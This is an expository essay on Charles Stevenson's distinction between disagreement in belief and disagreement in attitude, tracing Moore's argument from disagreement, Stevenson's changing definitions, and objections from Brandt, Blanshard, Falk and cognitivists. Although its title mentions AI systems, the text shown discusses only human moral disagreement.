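# Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude: Stevenson's distinction, its critics, and moral conflict between people and AI systems

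## What problem was the distinction meant to solve?

The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson (1908–1979) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in a series of writings between 1937 and 1963. People disagree in belief when they believe things that cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when they are for and against things in ways that no single outcome could satisfy. Stevenson thought that ethical disputes usually involve both, and that the disagreement in attitude is what makes them ethical.

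The distinction belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral words mean, what kind of mental state a moral judgement is, and what kinds of reasons can support one. Which moral judgements to accept is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson took a degree in English literature at Yale and went to Cambridge in 1930 intending to continue in the subject. There he met the critic I. A. Richards and the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and G. E. Moore, and switched to philosophy. His distinction began as a reply to one of Moore's arguments.

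A belief, as the term is used here, is a state of mind that represents how things are and can be true or false. An attitude, in Stevenson's broad sense, is any disposition to be for or against something, such as approval, desire, dislike or hatred. Stevenson illustrated the difference with a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker may wonder whether the expert believes the move is strong, or knows it is weak but doesn't want to play a strong one, out of charity. The first explanation is about what the expert believes and the second is about what the expert wants, and either the belief or the want could change without the other.

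Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements are beliefs or attitudes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric thinks it isn't. If their judgements are beliefs about a moral fact, they contradict each other just as they would in a dispute about the age of the Earth. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements consist at least partly in attitudes and are not simply beliefs about moral facts, so they have to explain the conflict by what Jane and Eric favour and oppose. Stevenson's emotivism was an early form of non-cognitivism. The modern form, expressivism, explains moral sentences by the attitudes they express. Contextualists hold that the claim a moral sentence expresses depends on the standards or information relevant where someone uses it, so "eating meat is wrong" may express one claim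 when Jane uses it and another when Eric does. The crudest version of this view, usually called subjectivism, holds that each speaker simply reports his or her own attitude, and Moore thought he could refute it in a few pages.

### Moore's argument from disagreement

Moore gave the argument its fullest form in his *Ethics* (1912), where he worked with the word "right". It runs as follows.

1. Suppose that "this action is right" means no more than "I have a certain feeling towards this action", approval for instance.
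2. Then a man who says "this is right" reports his own approval, and a man who answers "no, it is not right" reports that he himself does not approve.
3. Both reports can be true together, so neither man denies what the other asserts.
4. If neither denies what the other asserts, they do not differ in opinion. On this view, indeed, no two people ever could differ in opinion about whether an action is right.
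5. But people plainly do, at least sometimes.
6. So "this action is right" does not mean merely "I have a certain feeling towards it".

Moore compared two men disputing right and wrong to two men, one of whom says "I like sugar" and the other "I don't like sugar". The statements about sugar don't contradict each other, and on the subjectivist's account, neither do opposing claims about right and wrong.

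Ten years later Moore (1922), in *The Nature of Moral Philosophy*, used the same argument against a more careful opponent, Edward Westermarck. Westermarck held that to call an action wrong is to say that actions of that sort tend to make one indignant. This allows for the fact that people often judge an action wrong without feeling indignant at that moment, but it does not solve the problem of disagreement. What "wrong" meant would still depend on who was speaking, as it does with "I". Two people who argued over whether an action was wrong would no more contradict each other than if one said "I came from Cambridge to-day" and the other said that he himself did not. Moore raised the same objection to defining "better" by the speaker's desires.

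An obvious repair, which Moore considered in both works, is to let the speaker report the feelings of some group. If each speaker describes the feelings of his own society, then members of one society can contradict each other, but people from different societies never can, and Moore found that almost as hard to accept. If each describes the feelings of all mankind, anyone can contradict anyone else. But then the definition misdescribes what people think, because a man may judge an action wrong while knowing that some people don't disapprove of it.

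Moore wrote that his argument leaves open the possibility that people judge actions right only when, and only because, they have a certain feeling towards them. The argument counts against the further claim that they are asserting that they have the feeling. Stevenson's theory would later develop from this difference between having a feeling and asserting that one has it. Moore also became less confident between the two works. In 1912 he called the objection fatal and the proof conclusive, but in the essay he called it a very serious objection and said he was not satisfied that any of his arguments on the subject were absolutely conclusive.

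Moore's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that people who dispute about right and wrong differ in opinion, in the sense that one denies exactly what the other asserts. He presented this as a plain fact that anyone could observe.

### Three requirements for "good"

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (*Mind*, 1937), Stevenson agreed that the old definitions failed. He began from the complaint that people who ask "Is X good?" don't quite know what they are asking. A satisfactory definition, which he called "relevant", would let those who understood it say everything they wanted to say with the old word, so that they never needed to go back to it.

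Stevenson examined definitions of "good" in terms of somebody's desires or approval. He called them interest theories, after Ralph Barton Perry, who used "interest" for any favouring or disfavouring. His two examples were *desired by me*, which he ascribed to Hobbes, and *approved by most people*, which he ascribed to Hume. The two names are best read as labels, since Stevenson (1963) added a note when he reprinted the article in his collected essays, *Facts and Values*, admitting that he had oversimplified Hume, and perhaps Hobbes, though not in a way that weakened his points.

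Stevenson granted that people sometimes use "good" in these senses. He asked whether the definitions miss a further sense, which critics of interest theories repeatedly called vital but never managed to specify. He proposed to identify it by three requirements that common sense places on it.

A definition of "good" must let people disagree sensibly about whether something is good. Hobbes's definition doesn't, for a reason Moore gave in an essay Stevenson cited. It turns "This is good" and "No, it's not good" into "I desire this" and "That isn't so, for I don't". These statements don't contradict each other, and the speakers think they do only because they have confused their pronouns. "Desired by my community" also fails, since it leaves people from different communities nothing to disagree about. Hume's definition meets the requirement, because two people can hold incompatible beliefs about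 what most people approve of.

Stevenson also required goodness to have what he called magnetism, meaning that someone who recognises that a thing is good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favour. This excludes every definition that leaves out the speaker's own interest. Hume's definition fails because a person may see that the majority approves of something and feel no pull towards it himself. Hobbes's definition meets the requirement because it refers only to the speaker's own interest.

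Finally, scientific method alone must not be enough to establish that something is good. Both definitions fail this requirement. On Hobbes's, a speaker could prove an ethical judgement conclusively by showing that he was not mistaken about his own desires; on Hume's, roughly speaking, by taking a vote. Stevenson saw that a defender might retreat to a more refined definition, such as *most people would approve of X if they knew its nature and consequences*. He replied that this only postpones the vote, because investigators would first find out what X is like and what it leads to, and then count how many people would approve.

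That third requirement is the most open to challenge. If "good" really did mean what most informed people would approve of, then counting them would be the right way to find out what is good, and the count would seem to settle nothing only because we aren't used to the method. Stevenson had two replies. First, he imagined an aristocrat who says that the approval of most people, however well informed, has nothing to do with whether a thing is good. The aristocrat may have bad politics, but he doesn't seem to have misunderstood the word. Stevenson said that anyone who defines "good" so that the aristocrat must have misunderstood it has "dressed up democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". The second reply came from Moore's open-question argument. Whatever scientifically knowable properties a thing has, one can still ask whether a thing with those properties is good, and the question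 does not seem confused. Stevenson said only that he found it difficult to believe that it was. These replies support the requirement without proving it, and a reader who rejects it loses much of the reason for adopting Stevenson's theory. The requirement that people be able to disagree is less open to challenge, and Moore and Stevenson both start from it.

### What the critics had assumed

Stevenson held that one sense of "good" meets all three requirements. He thought a new kind of interest theory could explain it without any mysterious property, if the theory dropped the old assumption that ethical statements only describe people's interests. He argued that the major use of ethical statements is to change or strengthen those interests, and compared the difference between the old theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. Ethical words are fit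 for this use because they have emotive meaning, a tendency to produce feelings in people that has built up over the history of the words' use.

This gave Stevenson an answer to Moore. When one person says "This is good" and another says "No, it's bad", each is trying to change what the other favours, so they disagree in attitude whether or not their statements contradict each other. Critics of interest theories had correctly noticed that two people who report their own desires do not contradict each other, but they concluded that such people do not disagree. That follows only if every disagreement is a disagreement in belief, as disagreements in the natural sciences typically are. Stevenson thought the older interest theorists had invited this mistake by leaving out emotive meaning, which gave the impression that people use ethical judgements only to describe.

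Defenders of interest theories shared their critics' assumption. In a later essay, Stevenson named Hume, Westermarck, Perry and Richards among the many writers who give attitudes a central place in ethics but treat a dispute about what is good as a dispute over what attitudes people have. Such a dispute is still a disagreement in belief, because the two sides hold different beliefs about people's attitudes.

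Disagreement in attitude let Stevenson claim to satisfy his own requirements. People can disagree about what is good because their attitudes can clash. Goodness is magnetic because the speaker's own interest is part of what an ethical judgement is about. Science is not sufficient to settle ethical disputes because knowing the facts ends a clash of attitudes only where the clash depended on differing beliefs about them.

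Stevenson put the diagnosis to Moore directly in an essay for *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a volume of critical essays with Moore's replies, edited by Paul Schilpp. The essay focuses on the phrase "differ in opinion". If the phrase means having beliefs that would be expressed in incompatible statements, Moore may infer that two speakers do not differ in opinion when their reports of approval and disapproval are compatible. But then it is no longer obvious that people who say "right" and "not right" differ in opinion, only that they disagree somehow. If the phrase also covers clashes of attitude, they obviously do differ in opinion, and the compatibility of their statements does not show otherwise. On either reading, Moore loses a step he needs. Contextualists have since used the same gap in the argument, by allowing that two moral statements can both be true and placing the disagreement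 in the speakers' attitudes.

Stevenson also guessed that Moore had gone wrong because he could not understand how people might disagree in any sense without holding incompatible opinions. Moore replied that even when he wrote *Principia Ethica* (1903), he was quite capable of seeing that someone who says "Let's play poker" disagrees with someone who answers "No; let's listen to a record". But when he wrote *Ethics*, he said, it had not occurred to him that a dispute over whether an action is right might be merely a disagreement of that sort. The correction is fair to Moore, but Stevenson's logical point still stands, because overlooking a possibility damages an argument as much as misunderstanding it does.

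Moore accepted that his argument had been inconclusive. He even said he did not know whether he was more inclined to his old view or to the view that such disputes are disagreements in attitude alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* calls this a surprising concession. But Moore also pointed out that Stevenson's essay gave no positive reason to think that ethical disputes really are like the one about poker. People who say "right" and "not right" seem to contradict each other, and Moore counted that as some evidence, though not conclusive, that they do. He was right to object, because the distinction shows only that two people can disagree without contradicting each other. That is enough to block the argument of 1912, but Stevenson needed other grounds, which he offered elsewhere, to show that moral disputes are in fact of this kind.

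### The order of the texts

Stevenson did not publish his writings in the order he wrote them. His 1937 article in *Mind* uses the term "disagreement in interest". He had replaced "interest" with "attitude" by 1941, when he wrote a short essay called *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement*, but the essay did not appear until 1948, in a periodical named *Sigma*. By then the newer term was already in print, in the Moore volume of 1942 and in *Ethics and Language* (1944), which set out his full theory. The book concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution, and Yale apparently refused him tenure for this reason, after which he moved to the University of Michigan. *Facts and Values* (1963) collects ten earlier essays, beginning with the one from 1941, and adds a new one that reviews and corrects them. In a note there, he explains that he changed "interest" to "attitude" only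 to make the wording clearer, and that he still accepted Perry's conception of interest.

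## How did Stevenson define the two kinds of disagreement?

Stevenson's definitions require that two people's beliefs or attitudes be opposed and that at least one of them want to change or challenge what the other believes or favours. He described the opposition in almost the same way from 1937 to 1963, but he reworded the second requirement, the motive condition, nearly every time he stated it, and the wording affects who counts as disagreeing.

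### The wording from 1937 to 1963

In his 1937 article, Stevenson wrote that people disagree in belief when one believes something and the other disbelieves it. They disagree in interest, his earlier term for attitude, when one has a favourable interest in a thing, the other has an unfavourable one, and "neither is content to let the other's interest remain unchanged". His definition of disagreement in belief does not include this last condition.

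Stevenson gave beliefs a matching clause in an essay he wrote in 1941 and published in 1948. In 1942, in his essay on Moore, he relaxed the condition on attitudes so that one discontented person is enough. *Ethics and Language* (1944) relaxed the condition for both beliefs and attitudes, in wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. When he reprinted the 1937 article in 1963, he moved the clause from the definition to a parenthesis about "full-bodied" disagreement.

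| Text | Opposed beliefs | Opposed attitudes | Motive condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 article | A believes something, B disbelieves it | A has a favourable interest in a thing, B an unfavourable one | Interests only: neither is content to leave the other's unchanged |
| 1948 essay (written 1941) | A believes something, B believes its denial or something else incompatible with it | A's attitude is favourable, B's is unfavourable or less favourable | Neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged, or the other's attitude unchanged |
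| 1942 essay on Moore | Gives no definition under this name | A and B have opposed attitudes to something | At least one is trying to alter the other's attitude |
| 1944 book | A and B have opposed beliefs | A and B have opposed attitudes | At least one has a motive for altering or calling into question the other's belief or attitude |
| 1963 reprint of the 1937 article | As in 1937 | As in 1937 | For a "full-bodied" disagreement, neither is content with the discrepancy |

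The words "less favourable" widen the definition slightly. Two members of a hiring committee can both like a candidate and still disagree in attitude about her, if one likes her less and would hire someone else.

The change from "neither" to "at least one" matters more. Suppose a vegetarian wants his brother to give up meat, and the brother doesn't mind what anyone else eats or thinks about eating. Under the 1937 and 1941 wording, they do not disagree in attitude, because the brother is content to leave things as they are, but under the 1942 and 1944 wording they do. The newer wording is more plausible, since under the older one either brother could end a disagreement just by ceasing to care what the other thought.

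### Dinner and the proposed tax

Beliefs that cannot both be true may both be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith believes the couple's anniversary is in June and Jones believes it is in July. At least one of them must be wrong, and if the wedding was in May, both are. Similarly, two attitudes that cannot both be satisfied may both go unsatisfied.

Stevenson illustrated disagreement in attitude with two men who want to dine together but cannot agree on a restaurant. In the 1944 version, one wants music and the other wants quiet. They may agree on all the facts, including how loud the band is. Their disagreement will end when they want to go to the same place.

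The plan to eat together is essential to the example. Without it, each man could go where he liked and both preferences would be satisfied. On this point, Stevenson's formal definitions differ slightly from his summary. The definitions require one person to be for a thing and the other to be against it, while the summary requires that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. If one man loves olives and the other hates them, they disagree in attitude under the definitions but not under the summary, because both can have what they want at the same table. The summary is the stricter test, and later discussions have mostly used it.

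People can disagree about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. Suppose Mr. A believes that most voters will favour the proposed tax, and Mr. B believes that they won't. This is a disagreement in belief about the voters' attitudes. A and B may both want the tax to pass, and a count of the votes would show which of them was right. Stevenson remarked that people can likewise have "opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds".

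Stevenson needed this point to distinguish his theory from subjectivism (Oya, 2019, *Classical Emotivism*). If "tolerance is a virtue" merely reported that the speaker approves of tolerance, a hearer could contradict it by answering "you don't approve of it". The two would then disagree in belief about the speaker's attitude. But someone who thinks tolerance is a vice need not dispute that the speaker approves of it.

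The following table extends the tax example to every combination of opposed and shared views. In each row, A and B are discussing the tax, and each wants to persuade the other wherever they differ.

| Opposition | What they expect of the voters | What they want | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | A expects most to favour the tax, B does not | Both want it to pass | Disagreement in belief |
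| Attitudes only | Both expect most to favour it | A wants it to pass, B wants it to fail | Disagreement in attitude |
| Both | A expects most to favour it, B does not | A wants it to pass, B wants it to fail | Disagreement in belief and in attitude |
| Neither | Both expect most to favour it | Both want it to pass | Agreement in belief and in attitude |

*Ethics and Language* includes an example of disagreement in attitude without disagreement in belief. John's mother doesn't want him to play football because she worries about the dangers. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Ethical disputes more often involve both kinds of disagreement. Stevenson used a wage dispute of this kind to argue that disagreement in attitude predominates.

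### How a belief differs from an attitude

These examples assume that beliefs and attitudes are different states of mind. Stevenson treated both as dispositions and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguished them by their causal relations. When the chess expert opens weakly against a novice, an observer cannot tell from the move alone whether the expert acted on a mistaken belief or a charitable wish.

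Stevenson separated the two explanations by holding one state fixed and varying the other. The expert's choice to play or avoid the opening may change with his desire to win while his beliefs about the opening stay the same, or with his beliefs about its strength while his desire to win stays the same. An onlooker could therefore test which explanation was right, for instance by watching the expert play an opponent he had no reason to treat charitably.

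Stevenson conceded that the dispositions are too complex to specify easily, and he relied on people's everyday ability to tell a belief from a want. That ability is enough for the chess game, where everybody knows which state is the belief and which is the want. But the example does not show whether a moral judgement is a belief, an attitude or some combination, so Stevenson needed separate arguments for his view of ethics.

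Beliefs and attitudes can change separately, but they can also influence each other. Stevenson wrote that attitudes are often "functions of beliefs". For example, a child who comes to believe that a live coal will burn him stops wanting to touch it.

### "Do so as well"

Two people can disagree in attitude even though everything they say about themselves is true. Stevenson showed how by roughly translating "this is good" as "I do like this; do so as well". He took moral uses of "good" to concern approval, a stronger attitude than liking, so the moral version is "I approve of this; do so as well", and "this is bad" becomes "I disapprove of this; do so as well".

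Suppose A says that something is good and B says that it is bad. On this model, A reports approving of it and B reports disapproving of it, and both reports can be true. The rest of each sentence is an imperative. Imperatives are neither true nor false, so these two don't contradict each other as statements would. But A is asking B to approve, while B is asking A to disapprove, and they cannot both get what they ask for.

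The words "as well" are important because if A and B each obeyed a command only to change his attitude, they would swap sides, and neither would gain the ally he wanted.

A and B may also each know how the other feels, but they are trying to change each other's attitudes. In his essay on Moore, Stevenson wrote that such people are not "comparing introspective notes", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. People can disagree in attitude without describing their own states of mind. One person can say "Let's go to a cinema tonight" and the other can hold out for the symphony.

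Stevenson warned that the translation is inaccurate, because an imperative appeals to the hearer's conscious efforts and nobody can come to like something just by trying. He thought "this is good" works more subtly, by directing attention to the thing and suggesting a favourable attitude to it, which leaves the hearer free to answer with a suggestion of his own.

Stevenson was also less sure than the model implies that the original moral sentences are compatible. In the 1942 essay, he said that people use ethical terms so vaguely that they have not decided whether one speaker's "X is right" is logically incompatible with another's "X is not right." He thought a philosopher could define the terms either way and the disagreement in attitude would remain.

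### People who merely differ

By saying "Do so as well", the speaker expresses the motive condition, showing that they are not content with the hearer's present attitude. Stevenson placed no such condition on agreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him, people agree whenever their beliefs or attitudes converge.

Some people therefore neither agree nor disagree. Stevenson mentioned people who are all still undecided, and people who merely differ. People merely differ when their beliefs or attitudes diverge but they have no sufficient motive to make them alike. They may expect the difference to cause no clash, or be too timid, too aloof or too short of time to make an issue of it. They may also think that some people are too set in their ways to change, and that others can lead their own lives.

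The unequal treatment of agreement and disagreement suits Stevenson's subject, which was how moral problems arise between people and how people deal with them. People have nothing to deal with when nobody minds a difference, and they can usually stop once they agree.

A person can try to change someone's mind and still be open to changing their own. Stevenson said in 1937 that there need be "no domineering", since each person may be willing to listen to the other. Each of the two men planning dinner is normally ready to revise his preference in response to what the other says. *Ethics and Language* adds that a disagreement need not involve "forensic rivalry", and that both sides may benefit from influencing each other.

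By 1963, Stevenson thought the brief examples in his early essays too easily brought to mind people who form their ethical opinions carelessly and defend them inflexibly. To correct this impression, he described a committee member, Mr. A, who tentatively proposes amendments to a bill and argues for them at length. To his surprise, Mr. A convinces nearly everyone, and the others are ready to vote at once. He may then remind them of the weaknesses in his proposal, because he is still partly unsure of it and doesn't want a premature decision.

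Even a person with no doubts may want more from a discussion than agreement. Stevenson imagined a father who is confident his son should enter a certain profession and suspects he could persuade him by lying. The father may refuse to lie because he wants his son to go on trusting him, or because he values dealing with people on equal terms for its own sake.

### State or activity?

Later critics objected that the motive condition implies that two people who have never heard of each other cannot disagree, however opposed their views are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Stevenson by distinguishing the state of disagreement from the activity. People are in a state of disagreement when they hold opposed views, and they engage in the activity when they argue or contend over them. On this reading, Stevenson took the state for granted and used the motive condition to pick out the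 activity, because he was interested in how people conduct disputes.

Some passages support this reading. Just after describing people who leave their differences alone, *Ethics and Language* discusses circumstances, such as the need for concerted social action, that give them motives for arguing. It says that such arguing may change "disagreement in attitude to agreement", which implies that the disagreement existed before anyone had a motive to argue. In the essay published in 1948, Stevenson said that the difference between the two senses of "disagreement" is "essentially" the difference between the two oppositions, and he left out the motive condition. The 1963 reprint is the best evidence, because a disagreement that is not "full-bodied" is presumably still a disagreement.

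Other passages count against this reading. In Stevenson's definitions from 1937 to 1948, the condition reads as a requirement for all disagreement in attitude. *Ethics and Language* explicitly states that people who merely differ neither agree nor disagree. If the reading were right, it should instead state that they disagree without arguing. Stevenson's 1963 revision was also incomplete. The same volume reprints his 1941 and 1942 essays with the condition still in their definitions. Even the revised article describes two people trying to redirect each other's interest and adds, "It is in this sense that they disagree."

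The word "activity" fits only Stevenson's 1942 definition, which requires someone to be "trying". In his other definitions, someone is discontented with another person's view or has a motive for altering it, and a person can be in either state of mind for years without saying anything.

Stevenson probably used "disagreement" in two senses. He defined it as limited to differences that somebody minded, but elsewhere he sometimes let it cover differences that nobody minded. The distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude holds in both senses, because it depends on whether beliefs or attitudes are opposed.

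### Disagreement with oneself

Stevenson extended the idea to a single person who cannot decide what to approve of. In a 1950 essay that drew mostly on the American philosopher John Dewey, he wrote that while a person is undecided, half of him approves of an action and the other half disapproves. He decides when his attitudes come, at least in greater degree, to "speak with one voice". In 1963, Stevenson wrote that an undecided person is "in ethical disagreement with himself, so to speak", because he has the same opposed beliefs and attitudes that two people in a dispute would have between them.

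Only the last version of the motive condition can apply to a single person, because there is no other party whose attitude he could be discontented with. He can still be discontented with a discrepancy between his own attitudes, and he usually will be if he has to act.

Beliefs help a person who is torn about an action by connecting one attitude to another. Suppose he learns that the action will lead to a result he approves of. His approval of the result strengthens his approval of the action, perhaps enough to end the conflict. Stevenson thought the belief could not do this by itself, since learning about the result would not move someone who was indifferent to it.

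The distinction between having an attitude and having a belief about one applies here too. Someone who looks inward and concludes "I approve of this" has formed a belief about his own mind. A person making a moral decision has to resolve the conflict, and describing it accurately would not resolve it. Stevenson said that such a person is living through his conflict, while an introspective psychologist would only be looking at it.

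Stevenson later found that this account does not cover every kind of indecision. His counterexample was Mr. Z, who is convinced that he ought to vote in a local election but has paid so little attention that he knows hardly more than the candidates' names. Mr. Z reads about them and listens to their speeches to decide whom he ought to vote for. His attitudes to the candidates don't conflict, because he has none yet, only a desire to develop some. Stevenson said that the case required him to qualify his view but not to give it up. The qualification fits his account of disagreement between people, since *Ethics and Language* had already said that two undecided people neither agree nor disagree.

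## Why did Stevenson treat ethical disputes as clashes of attitude?

Ethical disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement, but Stevenson claimed that disagreement in attitude predominates. He made this claim in his 1941 essay and repeated it in 1963, referring readers back to the same pages. He supported it mostly with examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he put more work into developing his account than into arguing that it was better than its rivals.

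### The wage dispute

In Stevenson's main example, a union representative says that a company's workers ought to get higher wages, and the company's representative answers that they ought to get no more than they get now. The union is for higher wages, the company is against them, and each wants to change the other's mind. They may also disagree about the facts, such as how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, and how much more the company could pay and still make a profit.

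Stevenson thought that attitude predominates in ethical disputes partly because it determines which facts are relevant. Suppose the company says that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will call this irrelevant, even if it is true. Stevenson argued that wages paid so long ago, in such different circumstances, are unlikely to change what either side wants now. The cost of living and the company's finances might, so both sides treat them as relevant.

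He also thought attitude determines when the argument is over. If the company comes to favour the higher wage, the union will stop arguing, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living. But if they agree on every fact anyone has mentioned and still want different wages, neither will think the dispute is settled. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration, or give up hope of a peaceful settlement.

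Stevenson admitted that the parties in his pay negotiation are more stubborn and selfish than people in many ethical discussions. The example is also risky because the features he pointed out seem to belong to practical disputes in general. Two people haggling over a used car ignore facts that would move neither of them, and they stop when both are content with the price, but neither has to think the other is doing anything wrong.

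### Brandt on relevance

Stevenson's *The emotive conception of ethics and its cognitive implications* (1950) appeared in the same issue of the *Philosophical Review* as a critical paper by the American philosopher Richard Brandt. Brandt objected to Stevenson's treatment of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a man who turns against socialised medicine because any expression of approval would get him expelled from his favourite club. Brandt said that on the emotive theory this thought is as ethically relevant as any other the man might have had, though most people would say it was beside the point.

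Stevenson replied that calling a reason relevant sometimes means saying that it ought to make a difference. Most people would agree that the club ought not to affect the man's judgement, but that is itself an ethical judgement. Stevenson's task was to describe how people reach their judgements, which he could do without endorsing the reasons that moved them.

This reply means Stevenson doesn't have to hold that the club is a good reason, but it also weakens his argument from the wage dispute. Suppose the comparison with fifty years ago persuades the directors that their workers are already well off. The union will protest even more loudly that the comparison is irrelevant. The union can't mean that the comparison will leave everyone unmoved, so it must mean that the comparison ought not to count. Stevenson could answer that the protest expresses a further attitude, against letting such comparisons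 influence the decision. But then he would be assuming that a judgement about what ought to count is an attitude, when the wage dispute was supposed to help show that ethical judgements are attitudes.

Allan (2015) argues in *A Defence of Emotivism* that the main criticisms of Stevenson rest largely on a hasty reading of his works. This fairly answers Brandt's complaint about the club, but not the difficulty about the union's protest, which comes from Stevenson's own reply.

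### Could a moral belief do the same work?

Cognitivists, who take moral judgements to be beliefs, can accept most of what Stevenson observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, cognitivists and non-cognitivists can agree that moral disagreements typically come with clashes of desire and often arise from conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts. For a cognitivist, the union believes that the workers deserve more and the company believes that they don't. These beliefs can't both be true, and they partly explain what each side wants.

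A difference in moral belief explains the wage dispute about as well as Stevenson's account does. The cost of living is relevant, unlike the wages of fifty years ago, because it bears on what the workers deserve. The dispute can continue after the two sides agree about prices and profits because they still hold different moral beliefs. Stevenson showed that attitudes matter more to the dispute than beliefs about prices and profits do, but not that they matter more than beliefs about what the workers deserve.

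The cognitivist can also question whether the moral dispute ends when the attitudes agree. Suppose the company raises wages only to avoid a strike, and its representative still thinks the workers deserve no more. Both sides now favour the higher wage and the negotiation is over, but they still disagree about whether the higher wage is right. Stevenson could reply that the representative prefers to pay more without morally approving of it, so the two sides still disagree in attitude. That is a good reply, but he then has to explain what moral approval is.

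Two examples in Stevenson's 1937 article count against the theory that moral claims report people's attitudes, but they don't show that moral disputes are clashes of attitude rather than belief. In the first, you tell a man that he ought not to steal. Even if he fully acknowledges that you and almost everyone else disapprove of stealing, you will feel that you have failed to convince him unless he comes to disapprove of it too. In the second, a munitions maker who says that war is good won't give in when he learns that few people approve of war. He may insist all the more strongly, since he has more minds to change. But people argue in the same way about matters of fact. Someone who argues that the Earth is billions of years old won't feel that he has succeeded if his listener merely admits that most people think so.

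Stevenson's answer to cognitivists depended on what they thought moral beliefs were about. If the beliefs concerned something science can study, he thought any definition of it would exclude considerations people find relevant. Suppose someone defines "good" as whatever helps society to survive. A policy might do this while producing a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, so lacking in imagination that its literature has degenerated into advertising slogans. Most people would count that against the policy, but the definition makes it irrelevant. Stevenson's account allows for their objection, because anything people favour or oppose can affect their attitude to the policy.

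The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Moore's view escapes this objection, because Moore took moral beliefs to be about a unique non-natural property and did not define it. Stevenson argued that such a property explains nothing that emotive meaning and disagreement in attitude don't already explain. He said that non-natural qualities, without positive arguments for them, seem to be only "the invisible shadows cast by emotive meaning".

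Later realists have another option. Richard Boyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that everyone who uses "good" in moral contexts is talking about "a single objective property". A realist can say this without defining the word, and can leave the question of which facts bear on whether a thing has the property to inquiry, much as people could study water before they knew what it was made of.

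*Ethical Disagreement*, a 1950 article in the journal *Philosophy*, also asked whether Stevenson's theory fits what moral disagreement is like for the people involved. It considered cases where one person thinks a course of conduct is right, another thinks it is wrong, and each may act on that view. In judging the theory against experience, it followed a 1947 lecture by W. F. R. Hardie, who found some support in experience for both objectivism and a theory based on moral sentiment, and suspended judgement. He thought the philosophers who described moral experience most carefully tended to conclude that morality was objective, but were least convincing about how anyone could know moral truths. When he considered how people actually reflect and decide, he found the sentiment theory more attractive than it should be if the objectivists were wholly right.

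### The man who agrees that he did wrong

*Ethics and Language* gives an example that bears more directly on moral belief. People try to persuade a man that something he did was wrong. He replies that he is now fully persuaded, and that for this very reason he is more in favour of doing it again. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson says that we would scarcely take the man's claim to agree seriously. We would probably decide that he thinks the act is all right and wants to do it flagrantly to discredit a worn-out convention. We had been trying to make him disapprove of the act, and he still doesn't.

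The example seems to depend on internalism, which Mahon (2005), in *Emotivism and Internalism*, defines as the view that ethical judgements necessarily give the people who make them some motivation to act accordingly. Stevenson had relied on a similar idea in 1937, when he required goodness to have "magnetism". Mahon says Stevenson borrowed this argument from another philosopher and later abandoned it. If he did abandon it, he had not clearly done so by 1944, when he published the example.

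A philosopher can accept internalism and still hold that moral judgements are beliefs. W. D. Falk argued in 1945 that it would be odd for someone to say that he now knew he ought to pay his bills but still had no incentive to pay them. His explanation was that, roughly, a person has an obligation to do something if, on full and honest reflection, the thought of doing it moves him more than the thought of doing anything else. A judgement about that can be true or false, yet anyone who correctly judges that he has an obligation will have some motive to act on it. So Stevenson could be right that the man hasn't really agreed, even if moral judgements are beliefs.

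Other cognitivists reject internalism. They can point to people who don't care, such as someone who thinks it is wrong to fly abroad for a weekend but does so without reluctance. If such people are possible, attitudes may usually follow moral beliefs without being part of them. Even Stevenson's example can be read in a way that suits cognitivism. A teenager may steal for the thrill of doing wrong, and she might lose interest if she thought stealing was unpopular but not wrong. Stevenson acknowledged that his was one of several possible interpretations.

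The American philosopher Brand Blanshard made a related objection in 1949. Someone says with great feeling that an animal's suffering was bad, and says so again a week later with almost none, yet seems to be making the same point both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Stevenson explained the meaning of ethical judgements in terms of dispositions, and the feelings that accompany a disposition can vary a good deal. This answers Blanshard, but it doesn't help with the person who flies for the weekend, because she has no disposition to mind.

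In his 1950 essay, Stevenson questioned whether moral beliefs of that sort would matter. He imagined people who become convinced that something is good, in some philosopher's sense of the word, and then want even more to destroy it. They might even take special pride in doing what, in that sense, they ought not to do. He asked why anyone would study such an ethics rather than some "pleasantly innocuous" subject, such as the stamp issues of Andorra. But a cognitivist can agree that moral beliefs motivate most people most of the time, which is enough to make them more important than stamp issues.

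### Which attitudes are moral?

People can also oppose an act without thinking it wrong. Suppose two neighbours oppose a landlord's plan to evict a tenant. One thinks the eviction would be unjust. The other has no moral opinion about it, but enjoys hearing the tenant play the piano. They agree in attitude to the eviction, but only the first has made a moral judgement.

In 1950, Stevenson distinguished "peculiarly moral" attitudes from other attitudes. People experience them as guilt, remorse, indignation or shock, or as a heightened sense of security and inner strength when things go well. People also have attitudes to these attitudes. They are proud to recognise their moral approval when they act on it, and they tend to hide their conduct from themselves when they give in to temptation. In 1963, he added the example of a voter who is drawn to a candidate whose policy would profit him at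 his community's expense, and is ashamed of wanting to vote that way. By this standard, the first neighbour might feel indignant about the eviction and ashamed of keeping quiet, while the second would just be sorry to lose the music.

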